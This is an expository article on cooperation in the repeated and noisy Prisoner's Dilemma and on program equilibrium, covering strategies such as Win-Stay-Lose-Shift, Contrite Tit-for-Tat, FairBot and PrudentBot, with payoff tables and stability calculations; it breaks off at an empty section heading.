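The machines in these models carry out every move exactly as programmed, so their punishment states go unused when they cooperate. If players instead make mistakes, so that in each round a player has a small probability e of making the opposite move to the one its program chose, defections occur even in a fully cooperative population and the punishment states are used. A mutant that has lost the ability to punish can then earn a different amount from the original, whereas without mistakes the two earned the same.

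Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no program without random choices is an ESS when play is free of mistakes. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that if there is always some chance of a mistake, a program is an ESS provided that it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including those that only mistakes can produce. DefectBot meets this condition, and so does a cooperative program, a modified version of Tit-for-Tat.

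Ordinary Tit-for-Tat fails Boyd's condition. After one player defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. Either would do better to leave one defection unpunished, since that would restore mutual cooperation.

### What one slip costs

This example again uses the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, in an endless match where both players see the moves actually made, including their own slips. After the first slip, two Tit-for-Tat players alternate between 3 and −1 until another slip moves them to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run, all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages (2 + 3 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1 per round, however small e is. Two Grim players cooperate for about 1/(2e) rounds, or 50 if e is 1 per cent. They then defect forever, apart from slips, and average only 2e per round.

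Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, does much better. It is TAT-FOR-TIT with a cooperative opening. From the second round on, it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. If one of two copies slips, it earns 3 and the other earns −1. Both then defect for one round before returning to cooperation. The pair earns 2 points over the two disturbed rounds instead of 8, so each slip loses them 6 points, or 3 each. The pair slips at a rate of 2e per round, so each player averages about 2 − 6e.

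Few simple programs recover this well. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* covers all 16 deterministic programs whose moves depend only on the previous round and finds that, as slips become rare, only three cooperate fully with their copies: CooperateBot, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and a program that defects only after mutual defection. Of these, only Win-Stay-Lose-Shift can be a Nash equilibrium.

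A program with a slightly longer memory can also recover. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) analyses Contrite Tit-for-Tat, which it traces to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden. The program keeps track of each player's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. Contrite Tit-for-Tat defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not. After a slip, it keeps cooperating while its opponent retaliates for one round, and then both cooperate again. Each slip lowers the combined score of a pair of copies by 4 points, so they average about 2 − 4e.

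The table gives long-run averages for small e.

| Resident program | A resident against its copies | CooperateBot against residents | DefectBot against residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 2 − 5e | 5e |
| Grim | 2e | −1 + 4e | 2e |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 2 − 6e | 0.5 + e | 1.5 − e |
| Contrite Tit-for-Tat | 2 − 4e | 2 − 5e | 5e |

With slips, CooperateBot can invade a population of Tit-for-Tat without drift, because it earns nearly twice as much as the residents. It spreads quickly, and DefectBot can then invade. Grim keeps CooperateBot out, but slips have already made cooperation collapse among Grim players.

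CooperateBot cannot drift into a population of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in this way. After a slip against CooperateBot, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift keeps defecting and earning 3 per round until another slip occurs, which leaves CooperateBot with an average of about 0.5. The defecting state is now well worth keeping. If each state reduces the payoff by k per round, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift nets 2 − 6e − 2k, compared with 0.5 + e − k for CooperateBot and 1.5 − e − k for DefectBot. With e at 1 per cent, it resists both as long as k is below about 0.45. This calculation assumes that matches are long enough to contain several slips. If they usually end before the first slip, the defecting state is again almost never used.

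Contrite Tit-for-Tat gains much less from punishment. It punishes a CooperateBot's slip for only one round, so its advantage over CooperateBot is just e per round. It needs three states, and the two extra states reduce its payoff by 2k, so it keeps CooperateBot out only if k is below e/2, or 0.005 when e is 1 per cent.

### When Win-Stay-Lose-Shift loses its protection

Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, as against TAT-FOR-TIT, DefectBot earns 3 and 0 alternately, so it averages 1.5, less than the 2 that residents earn. As the frequency of slips, e, increases, the residents' payoff falls faster than DefectBot's, and the two are equal when e reaches about 15 per cent.

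With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same alternation gives DefectBot 3 and 1, an average of 2, which is what residents would earn without slips. With slips, DefectBot earns more than residents, 2 − e compared with about 2 − 3e.

Boerlijst and colleagues give the exact condition when matches continue after each round with probability δ and slips are rare. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is evolutionarily stable only if

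T + δP < R + δR.

The left side is the payoff from defecting on a cooperating resident and then sitting through one round of mutual defection, after which cooperation resumes. The right side is the payoff from cooperating in both rounds. With payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, the condition is 3 < 2 + 2δ, which holds for any δ above one half. With payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, it becomes 3 + δ < 2 + 2δ, which no δ below 1 satisfies. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that slips can stabilise some conditional cooperators, but only if the benefits of cooperation are neither too low nor too high.

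### Fudenberg and Maskin's efficiency theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, reached a stronger conclusion than Boyd, that evolution leads to cooperation when mistakes are rare. Bernergård (2010), in seminar notes with the same title, sets out their assumptions. Players use finite machines and care about their long-run average payoff. Mistakes are so rare that players compare payoffs without mistakes first, then payoffs given one mistake, then given two, and so on. A machine is stable if it meets a version of neutral stability adapted to these comparisons. A stable machine must earn at least the lowest payoff a player can receive when the two players' total is as high as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation gives the highest total, so a stable machine must average 2 with its copies.

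Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, illustrates the argument with a program that alternates between cooperation and defection and, if anyone breaks the pattern, defects forever. Its copies average 1 per round against each other. If programs never make mistakes, no mutant can displace it, because leaving the pattern brings permanent punishment. But when mistakes are possible, one eventually breaks the pattern anyway. A mutant can then cooperate once as a signal, keep cooperating if its opponent does the same, and otherwise defect like the resident program. After the break, the mutant earns almost 2 per round against its copies, while residents earn 0 against each other, and it loses almost nothing against residents.

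The general proof applies this idea to the sequence of moves that leaves a resident with the worst prospects. Such a sequence must exist because a finite machine has finitely many states. If play after it is inefficient, a mutant can signal there and imitate residents everywhere else. A stable machine must therefore return to efficient play even after the worst sequence. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift does so within two rounds, and Maskin reports that it is evolutionarily stable for the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1.

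Binmore and Samuelson reached a similar conclusion by penalizing extra states, which leaves residents with no spare state for punishing a mutant's signal. In Fudenberg and Maskin's model, by contrast, residents can have any number of punishment states, but harsh punishments become a weakness when mistakes trigger them.

The theorem does not guarantee efficiency in every game. Maskin describes one in which the highest total payoff is 5, split 4 and 1, while a stable program earns each player only 2. Its punishment gives the deviating player 1 and the other player 4. Since this is already the highest total, a mutant and its copy can't earn more together during the punishment.

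Boyd's result that DefectBot is stable is compatible with Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem because the two use different limits. Tit-for-Tat loses a point in its first round with DefectBot, so without slips it must make up more than 1/18 of the population to displace DefectBot in ten-round matches, but only about 0.05 per cent in matches of a thousand rounds. Boyd allows mutants to be arbitrarily rare, so the lost point is enough to stop them from spreading. Fudenberg and Maskin count only long-run average scores, which a single lost point does not affect.

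Boerlijst and colleagues simulated a process close to the replicator equation, with endless matches, an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and random mutants that each began with a share of 0.11 per cent. DefectBot and Grim both count as evolutionarily stable in this setting, yet neither lasted long, because the mutants were common enough to profit from meeting one another. With payoffs of T = 5.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, all 100 runs that began with DefectBot ended in cooperation, 79 of them with Contrite Tit-for-Tat or close variants and 21 with another program that keeps track of standing. When T was 3.5, 71 runs ended with Contrite Tit-for-Tat or similar programs and 20 with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift or similar ones. The other 9 settled into alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

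### Misperception and alternating moves

Contrite Tit-for-Tat succeeds in those simulations because both players recognize a slip when it happens. If one player wrongly believes that the other defected, the two disagree about who is in good standing. Each then treats its own defections as justified, and they alternate retaliation as Tit-for-Tat does, averaging (T + S)/2, which is 1 with the payoffs used here. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift recovers from misperceptions as quickly as from slips.

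But Win-Stay-Lose-Shift depends on simultaneous moves. If players take turns, its copies no longer return to mutual cooperation after a mistake. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues calculated payoffs for such a game with errors in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). Two copies of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift earned 106.5 over a match and two of Tit-for-Tat earned 104.5, while two copies of a program called Forgiver earned 174.8. Forgiver defects once after an opponent exploits it and then cooperates again. Even so, DefectBot and Grim were the only strict Nash equilibria among the programs they compared. Park, Nowak and Hilbe found in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) that when moves alternate and errors occur, no cooperative program that remembers only one round is evolutionarily stable.

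### If each extra state can fail

All these results assume the same error rate for every program. A larger machine has more parts that can fail, so its error rate might grow with its size. As an illustration that does not come from a published model, suppose that a machine with n states slips with probability nq in each round. CooperateBot and DefectBot then slip at rate q, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift slips at rate 2q. A version of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift with one redundant state follows the same strategy but slips at rate 3q.

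| Program | States | Average against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, small q | Average when q is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 2 | 2 − 12q | 1.885 |
| The same with a redundant state | 3 | 2 − 13q | 1.875 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1.5 − q | 1.490 |
| CooperateBot | 1 | 0.5 + q | 0.510 |

The redundant state reduces its owner's payoff by only q, but it reduces the pair's combined payoff by 6q. A player that slips earns 3 and then 0 instead of a total of 4, so it loses 1 point. Its opponent earns −1 and then 0, so it loses 5. Because most of the loss falls on the opponent, selection removes unreliable parts slowly, as if each state carried a penalty of k = q.

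A fixed charge per state makes an unused punishment state purely a disadvantage, whereas errors also cause the defections that bring punishment into use. In this illustration, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift keeps out both one-state programs until q reaches nearly 6 per cent, even though it makes errors twice as often as they do. Tit-for-Tat does not benefit from replacing the charge with errors, since its copies average 1 against each other at any error rate and CooperateBot still earns almost 2 against them.

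The assumption that errors grow in proportion to size may be wrong for many machines. Engineers often add parts to detect and correct faults, so a larger program could be more reliable than a smaller one.

### Whether larger machines win

Experiments with large collections of programs test whether more states or computation could bring benefits that outweigh such losses. For *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran tournaments among 176 programs, some written by people and others trained automatically to score well against a library of opponents. Matches lasted 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they repeated each tournament 50,000 times.

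Trained programs took the first eleven places when there were no errors. When each move had a 5 per cent chance of being reversed, a human-designed program named DBS won with an average score of 2.573 per round. DBS builds a model of its opponent and tries to tell accidents from deliberate changes in behaviour. Two programs trained in noise came next, a small neural network with 2.534 and a 16-state machine with 2.515. DBS took about six times as long to run as the 16-state machine, but running time did not affect the scores. DBS did not win when the error rate was 1 per cent.

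| Trained machine | Average without errors | Average with 5 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 states, trained without errors | 2.910 | 2.393 |
| 16 states, trained without errors | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16 states, trained with errors | 2.919 | 2.515 |

The larger machine trained without errors beat the 4-state machine when there were no errors, but did slightly worse in noise. Training in noise raised its score there by 0.14 and lowered its score without errors by only 0.03. Extra states helped in noise only when the machine had been trained for it. Harper and colleagues concluded that complex programs can be very effective, contrary to the lesson many people drew from Tit-for-Tat's early tournament victories. However, their programs played every opponent in a fixed list, so the tournament doesn't show which would remain after the weaker ones had disappeared. Later research on trained programs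 includes *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which combines deep reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm.

A list of submitted and trained programs also reflects the choices of whoever compiled it. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, avoided this by enumerating every machine of a given size. There are 22 behaviourally distinct machines with up to two states and 956 with up to three. Each played all the others, with no errors and no penalty for additional states. Among the two-state machines in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Grim had the highest average score and Tit-for-Tat ranked far lower.

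Larger machines did better against small opponents, but the gains shrank. Wolfram's payoffs are negative, so scores closer to zero are better. Against all two-state machines, the best two-state machine averaged about −0.87, the best three-state machine −0.80 and the best four-state machine −0.77. A ten-state machine, which Wolfram found by repeated mutation and selection, averaged −0.73. On these figures, a penalty of 0.05 per state would outweigh the gain from the fourth state but not the gain from the third. The next six states added less than 0.01 each on average, although a more thorough search might find a better ten-state machine.

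The benefit of size was clearer in a game where one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. A ten-state machine found in the same way got the maximum score against every two-state machine by using different groups of states for different opponents. Larger machines do better partly because the best one is chosen from a much larger set. Wolfram also found no strong relation between a machine's score in this game and the complexity of its behaviour.

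These rankings weight all machines equally, so they describe only the start of an evolutionary process. Grim scores well against a mixture of every possible machine, many of which are easy to exploit. If Grim spread, it would mostly meet copies of itself, and a single mistake would then end cooperation permanently.

### Inferring motives from noisy behaviour

A program can also deal with errors by asking what kind of opponent would have produced the moves it has seen. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built such a program, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action that maximises

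own payoff + (opponent's payoff × probability that the opponent is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

At the start of a match, this probability is one half, with the other half split equally among the rival types in the simulation. After each move, the program calculates how likely each type was to make it, allowing for errors, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also has to estimate what the opponent believes about it. If Alice refuses to help Bob at the first opportunity, she is probably selfish, but if Bob has just refused to help her, she may be a Reciprocator responding to him. To avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, the program keeps one shared set of beliefs, based on the events both players have observed.

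Its forgiveness therefore depends on the opponent's record. An early defection counts heavily against an opponent, but the same defection after long cooperation looks like an accident. Generous Tit-for-Tat, by comparison, forgives every defection with the same probability.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the program in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, DefectBot, Tit-for-Tat, Generous Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, Forgiver and programs designed to extort cooperation. They used a Moran process with 100 players, in which a randomly chosen player copies another and is more likely to copy higher earners. New types appeared so rarely that each usually took over or died out before the next arrived. They measured the share of time the population spent with each type, which is close to stochastic stability.

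Without the Reciprocator, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was the most common cooperative program when moves were simultaneous, and Forgiver was the most common when they alternated. Cooperation among these programs broke down once the error rate passed 10 per cent. The Reciprocator remained the most common type at two to three times that rate, and it led in both versions of the game without adjustment. DefectBot still won at the highest error rates or in very short matches.

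The Reciprocator also works in games that are new to it. In a second experiment, 10 players faced a new decision in every round, with randomly generated costs and benefits. With an error rate of 2.5 per cent, the Reciprocator became the most common type in matches of three rounds or more. In nine-round matches, it outcompeted selfish players when the error rate was below 30 per cent. It was less robust to misperception when players met only once but could watch one another's other meetings. Selfish players then took over once 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong, because the beliefs that players were supposed to share no longer matched.

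Selection in these simulations acts only on the payoffs of the games, so the computation needed for inference does not reduce a program's fitness. A penalty for computation could matter most in short matches. The Reciprocator recognises selfish players within a few rounds but takes longer to tell an unconditional altruist from another Reciprocator, and until it does, it treats the altruist well. In a short match, an altruist that does no inference would therefore earn almost as much as the resident Reciprocators, and even a small penalty for modelling could be enough to let it spread, which could in turn let selfish players spread. The Reciprocator also starts with a list of the rival types, and the results do not show how it would fare against a type missing from that list.

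## Programs that read each other's source code

The Bayesian Reciprocator has to infer its opponent's type from moves, which takes several rounds. A program that can read its opponent's source code has that information before the first move, so it can cooperate conditionally even in a one-round game.

In a program game, each player submits a program to play an ordinary game, such as the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action, and the players earn the usual payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

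### Matching programs and the folk theorem

McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Rubinstein presented it in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave the concept its name and linked it to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot.

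With the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium outcome of a single round.

Tennenholtz extended this to a folk theorem for games with any number of players. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point.

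In the proof, every player submits the same program. It contains each player's agreed strategy and the strategies that hold each possible deviator to the threat point. If all the submitted texts match, the program plays its owner's part of the agreement. If one player's text differs, the program plays its owner's part in punishing that player. A deviator therefore gets at most the threat point, which is no more than the agreement gives.

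In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 0. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, they earn 3q − p and 3p − q, and any probabilities that leave both players with at least 0 can occur in equilibrium. For example, the first player may always cooperate while the second cooperates a third of the time, which gives them 0 and about 2.67. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur.

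Text matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a single comment in one copy makes two such programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of different CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

In a later paper also called *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge considered comparing programs by their behaviour instead of their text. A general test of whether two programs behave alike is unrealistic, so they used a restricted language in which programs can check logical conditions on each other's behaviour. This approach has difficulty with circular conditions. Barasz and colleagues note that if each program's action depends on the other's, there may be several consistent outcomes or none.

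### How FairBot cooperates with itself

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can encode statements about programs and proofs as statements about numbers, so PA can prove facts about what a program does. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

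When FairBot meets its own copy, each program's action depends on a proof about the other's action, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent. Barasz and colleagues show that the two cooperate, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. The result depends on Löb's theorem, by which PA can prove a statement Q if it can prove "if Q has a proof, then Q is true".

Let Q be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy.

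1. If Q had a proof, FairBot's search would find it and FairBot would cooperate, so Q would be true.
2. PA can verify this from FairBot's code, so PA proves "if Q has a proof, then Q is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the first step as a hypothetical assumption about what the program would do if a proof existed.

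Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then Q is true". Suppose S has a proof. PA can then also prove that S has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. These two proofs together give a proof of Q, and step 2 shows that Q is then true. So if S has a proof, Q is true, which is what S means. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves S. Since S has a proof, Q follows.

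No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that no proof of cooperation exists. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent, because proving that any statement lacks a proof in PA would also prove PA's consistency.

The two FairBots don't need identical source code to cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of A makes B true, and a proof of B makes A true. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B". FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

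FairBot's search has no limit, so no one could actually run it. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation", searches only up to a fixed proof length. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is high enough.

### PrudentBot's additional test

FairBot earns 2 from CooperateBot when it could earn 3 by defecting, which Barasz and colleagues consider a design flaw. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that happens not to make its host sicker, and argue that nobody owes such a virus cooperation in return.

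PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3. FairBot and PrudentBot itself both pass, so each achieves mutual cooperation with PrudentBot, again by Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot runs the test against DefectBot in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule out such a proof because it cannot prove its own consistency.

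PrudentBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, a program whose actions depend only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour. They show that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it must cooperate with CooperateBot if PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. PrudentBot can tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart because it also tests its opponent against a third program.

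No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot also misses some chances to cooperate. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?*, with help from the language model Claude, described a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation. The variant cooperates with copies of itself and no opponent can exploit it, but PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 is too weak to prove that the variant defects against DefectBot. Stronger axioms would solve this case, and Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use them safely.

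### Simulation without endless recursion

Running the opponent's program is a more direct way to predict it. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's action.

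When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the average chain contains 1/ε runs, or 20 if ε is 5 per cent. The last run cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit-for-Tat, except that it responds to a simulation instead of the previous round.

An opponent that defects with probability q earns 2 − (2 − 3ε)q against ε-grounded FairBot, so it gains nothing by defecting if ε is at most 2/3. Against DefectBot, ε-grounded FairBot earns −ε on average, while FairBot earns 0. Its advantage over FairBot is that it doesn't need to prove anything about its opponent, which may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

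Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that simulation-based and proof-based programs can also cooperate with each other. DupocBot and ε-grounded FairBot do so without changes. ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot must be adjusted slightly to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability instead of always. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

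### What simulation can sustain

With more than two players, ε-grounded FairBot may never stop running, because the number of simulations can grow without end if every program simulates two others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with ε = 0.1 the process has at most a one in nine chance of stopping.

In their solution, each program first draws a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. It then simulates all the programs in those rounds and controls the random numbers they receive, so that every simulated program has fewer earlier rounds than the program that started the simulation. If the actual programs share a source of random numbers, their interaction is equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε. The programs can respond to the entire simulated history, and Cooper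 and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for payoffs strictly above the threat points. Storing and reusing simulation results keeps the expected running time finite.

Without shared random numbers, programs may be unable to coordinate a punishment. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and each get 10 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, however, everyone gets 9 regardless of what the third does. A program can defect three quarters of the time so that each of the others detects this with probability at most three quarters, independently of the other. Both then hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases, and the defector averages at least 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead, the defector still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs relying only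 on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, provided no program can punish others by running forever.

Running more simulations deters cheating in some games. Suppose an investor can keep $3 or send it to a partner, who receives $6 and either returns $4 or keeps everything. If the partner's program keeps everything with probability q, and the investor's program sends the money only if the partner returns $4 in one simulation, the partner averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. This is $2.25 at q = 1/4, more than the $2 earned by a partner that always returns $4. If the investor's program instead requires the partner to return $4 in two independent simulations, the partner averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which never exceeds $2.

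The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 avoids the coordination problem. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, so each player's payoff is the sum of the separate effects of the two actions. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games with this property, even without shared randomness.

### Which programs resist invasion

These results concern Nash equilibrium, which does not determine what survives in a population. Oesterheld told Filan in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that researchers in this area almost always use Nash equilibrium, and that they have an intuition about which programs are robust but usually do not formalise it.

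The following calculations are illustrations and do not come from a published model. They assume random matching, one round per match, free and accurate reading of source code, and unlimited proof searches. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
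| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

DefectBot is an ESS in the ordinary one-round game, but here it is not even neutrally stable. CliqueBot and DefectBot both earn 0 when they meet, and DefectBot also earns 0 against itself, but CliqueBot earns 2 against its own copies. If CliqueBot's share of the population is y, it averages 2y and DefectBot averages 0. CliqueBot can therefore invade from any starting share, though it grows slowly at first. Under the replicator equation, it takes about 51 units of time to rise from 1 per cent of the population to half. FairBot and PrudentBot can invade DefectBot in the same way.

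CliqueBot is an ESS. Its copies earn 2 from each other, while any other program earns at most 0 against it. Because CliqueBot compares texts, even a mutant that differs only by an unused line of code does strictly worse than CliqueBot. A single type of mutant must exceed half the population to spread, since it can earn no more than 2 from its own copies.

That protection also makes the outcome depend on history. If two rival versions of CliqueBot have shares x and 1 − x, their average payoffs are 2x and 2(1 − x), so whichever starts above one half takes over. At an even split, the population averages only 1. With more than two versions, the one that starts out most common takes over.

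Evolutionary stability does not guarantee full cooperation either. A version of CliqueBot that cooperates with its copies half the time, each choosing at random, earns 1 on average against them. Every other program earns at most 0 against it, so it is also an ESS. Ordinary CliqueBot can displace it only after reaching a third of the population.

FairBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs but is only neutrally stable. No program can earn more than 2 against it, and any program that earns 2 must cooperate with it. CooperateBot does so and also earns 2 against its own copies, so it can drift into the population. When CooperateBot's share is y, a rare DefectBot averages 3y while the residents average 2, so DefectBot can spread once y exceeds 2/3. PrudentBot can spread at any positive y, because it averages 3y + 2(1 − y) = 2 + y.

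PrudentBot also makes the population less vulnerable to DefectBot. In a population of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, FairBot always earns 2, while CooperateBot earns 2 − 3z, where z is PrudentBot's share. If CooperateBot and FairBot each start with half the population and a few PrudentBots enter, then under the replicator equation CooperateBot disappears and PrudentBot ends with about a quarter of the population. New CooperateBots then earn only 1.25, so they can no longer drift in.

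PrudentBot is only neutrally stable. FairBot earns as much as PrudentBot when no CooperateBots are present, so drift may eliminate PrudentBot. When the population contains only PrudentBot and the FairBot variant it does not cooperate with, whichever makes up more than half takes over.

Another harmless mutant is Barasz and colleagues' JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It earns 2 from PrudentBot and 2 from its own copies. Another mutant that cooperated only with the exact texts of FairBot, PrudentBot and itself would earn 2 from PrudentBot and 3 from JustBot, so it would gain as soon as any JustBots were present. PrudentBot is therefore not robust against indirect invasions, although this invader still cooperates with PrudentBot and with its own copies.

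### Does drift lead back to defection?

Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, announced its results in a forum post also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. A commenter objected that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate too readily to survive evolution. In a population of FairBots, exploitable programs such as CooperateBot would accumulate until DefectBot could spread. Starting with PrudentBot would not help, because it could change into FairBot and fails to punish most exploitable programs. The commenter concluded that such populations would end in defection unless they happened to become populations of CliqueBots, which are stable.

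The objection is right about drift. In a finite population of N players, if CooperateBot and FairBot are equally likely to be copied, the descendants of a single CooperateBot have a chance of about 1.5/N of reaching two thirds of the population. That chance is 1.5 per cent in a population of 100, so CooperateBots will eventually reach two thirds if mutations continue and no PrudentBots appear.

But DefectBot's success is temporary under the replicator equation if any FairBots remain. DefectBot's share grows relative to FairBot's only while CooperateBots outnumber FairBots by more than two to one, and CooperateBot's share shrinks relative to FairBot's whenever DefectBots are present. Suppose a few DefectBots enter a population that has drifted to 80 per cent CooperateBots and 20 per cent FairBots. DefectBot's share rises to about 18 per cent and then falls back towards zero, leaving about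 45 per cent CooperateBots and 55 per cent FairBots. If CooperateBots start at 95 per cent, DefectBot's share reaches about 89 per cent, but FairBots eventually make up almost the whole population.

In a finite population, the last FairBots could die out by chance during such an episode, leaving only DefectBots. Even then, defection would not be stable, contrary to the objection, because a new FairBot or CliqueBot earns the same as the DefectBots while it is alone and more once it has a copy to meet. Continued mutation would more plausibly produce alternating periods of cooperation and defection, unless a clique took over.

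In another forum discussion of these programs, a commenter argued that selection would help PrudentBot, because TrollBots would become rare in almost any diverse population and PrudentBot would do better than FairBot wherever CooperateBots were present. The payoffs support both claims. TrollBot earns 2 from CooperateBot but 0 from FairBot, PrudentBot and its own copies, so it cannot spread among conditional cooperators. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot equals CooperateBot's share of the population, so it is largest when DefectBot is most dangerous. The advantage disappears along with the CooperateBots, so selection does not preserve PrudentBot for the next time they drift in.

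All these calculations assume that reading source code doesn't lower a program's payoff. If it did at all, CooperateBot would have the same kind of advantage over FairBot that it has over Tit-for-Tat when each state a program uses lowers its payoff.

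## Programs that pay to model their opponent

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant analysed how FairBot and PrudentBot fare when reasoning about an opponent lowers a program's payoff. Even a tiny penalty for modelling breaks up cooperation between two FairBots, because either player would gain by switching to CooperateBot and avoiding the penalty. Garrabrant nevertheless found a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of three programs, that keeps nearly all the benefit of cooperation. He had expected mutual defection to be the only equilibrium, because the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot.

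### Costs and best replies

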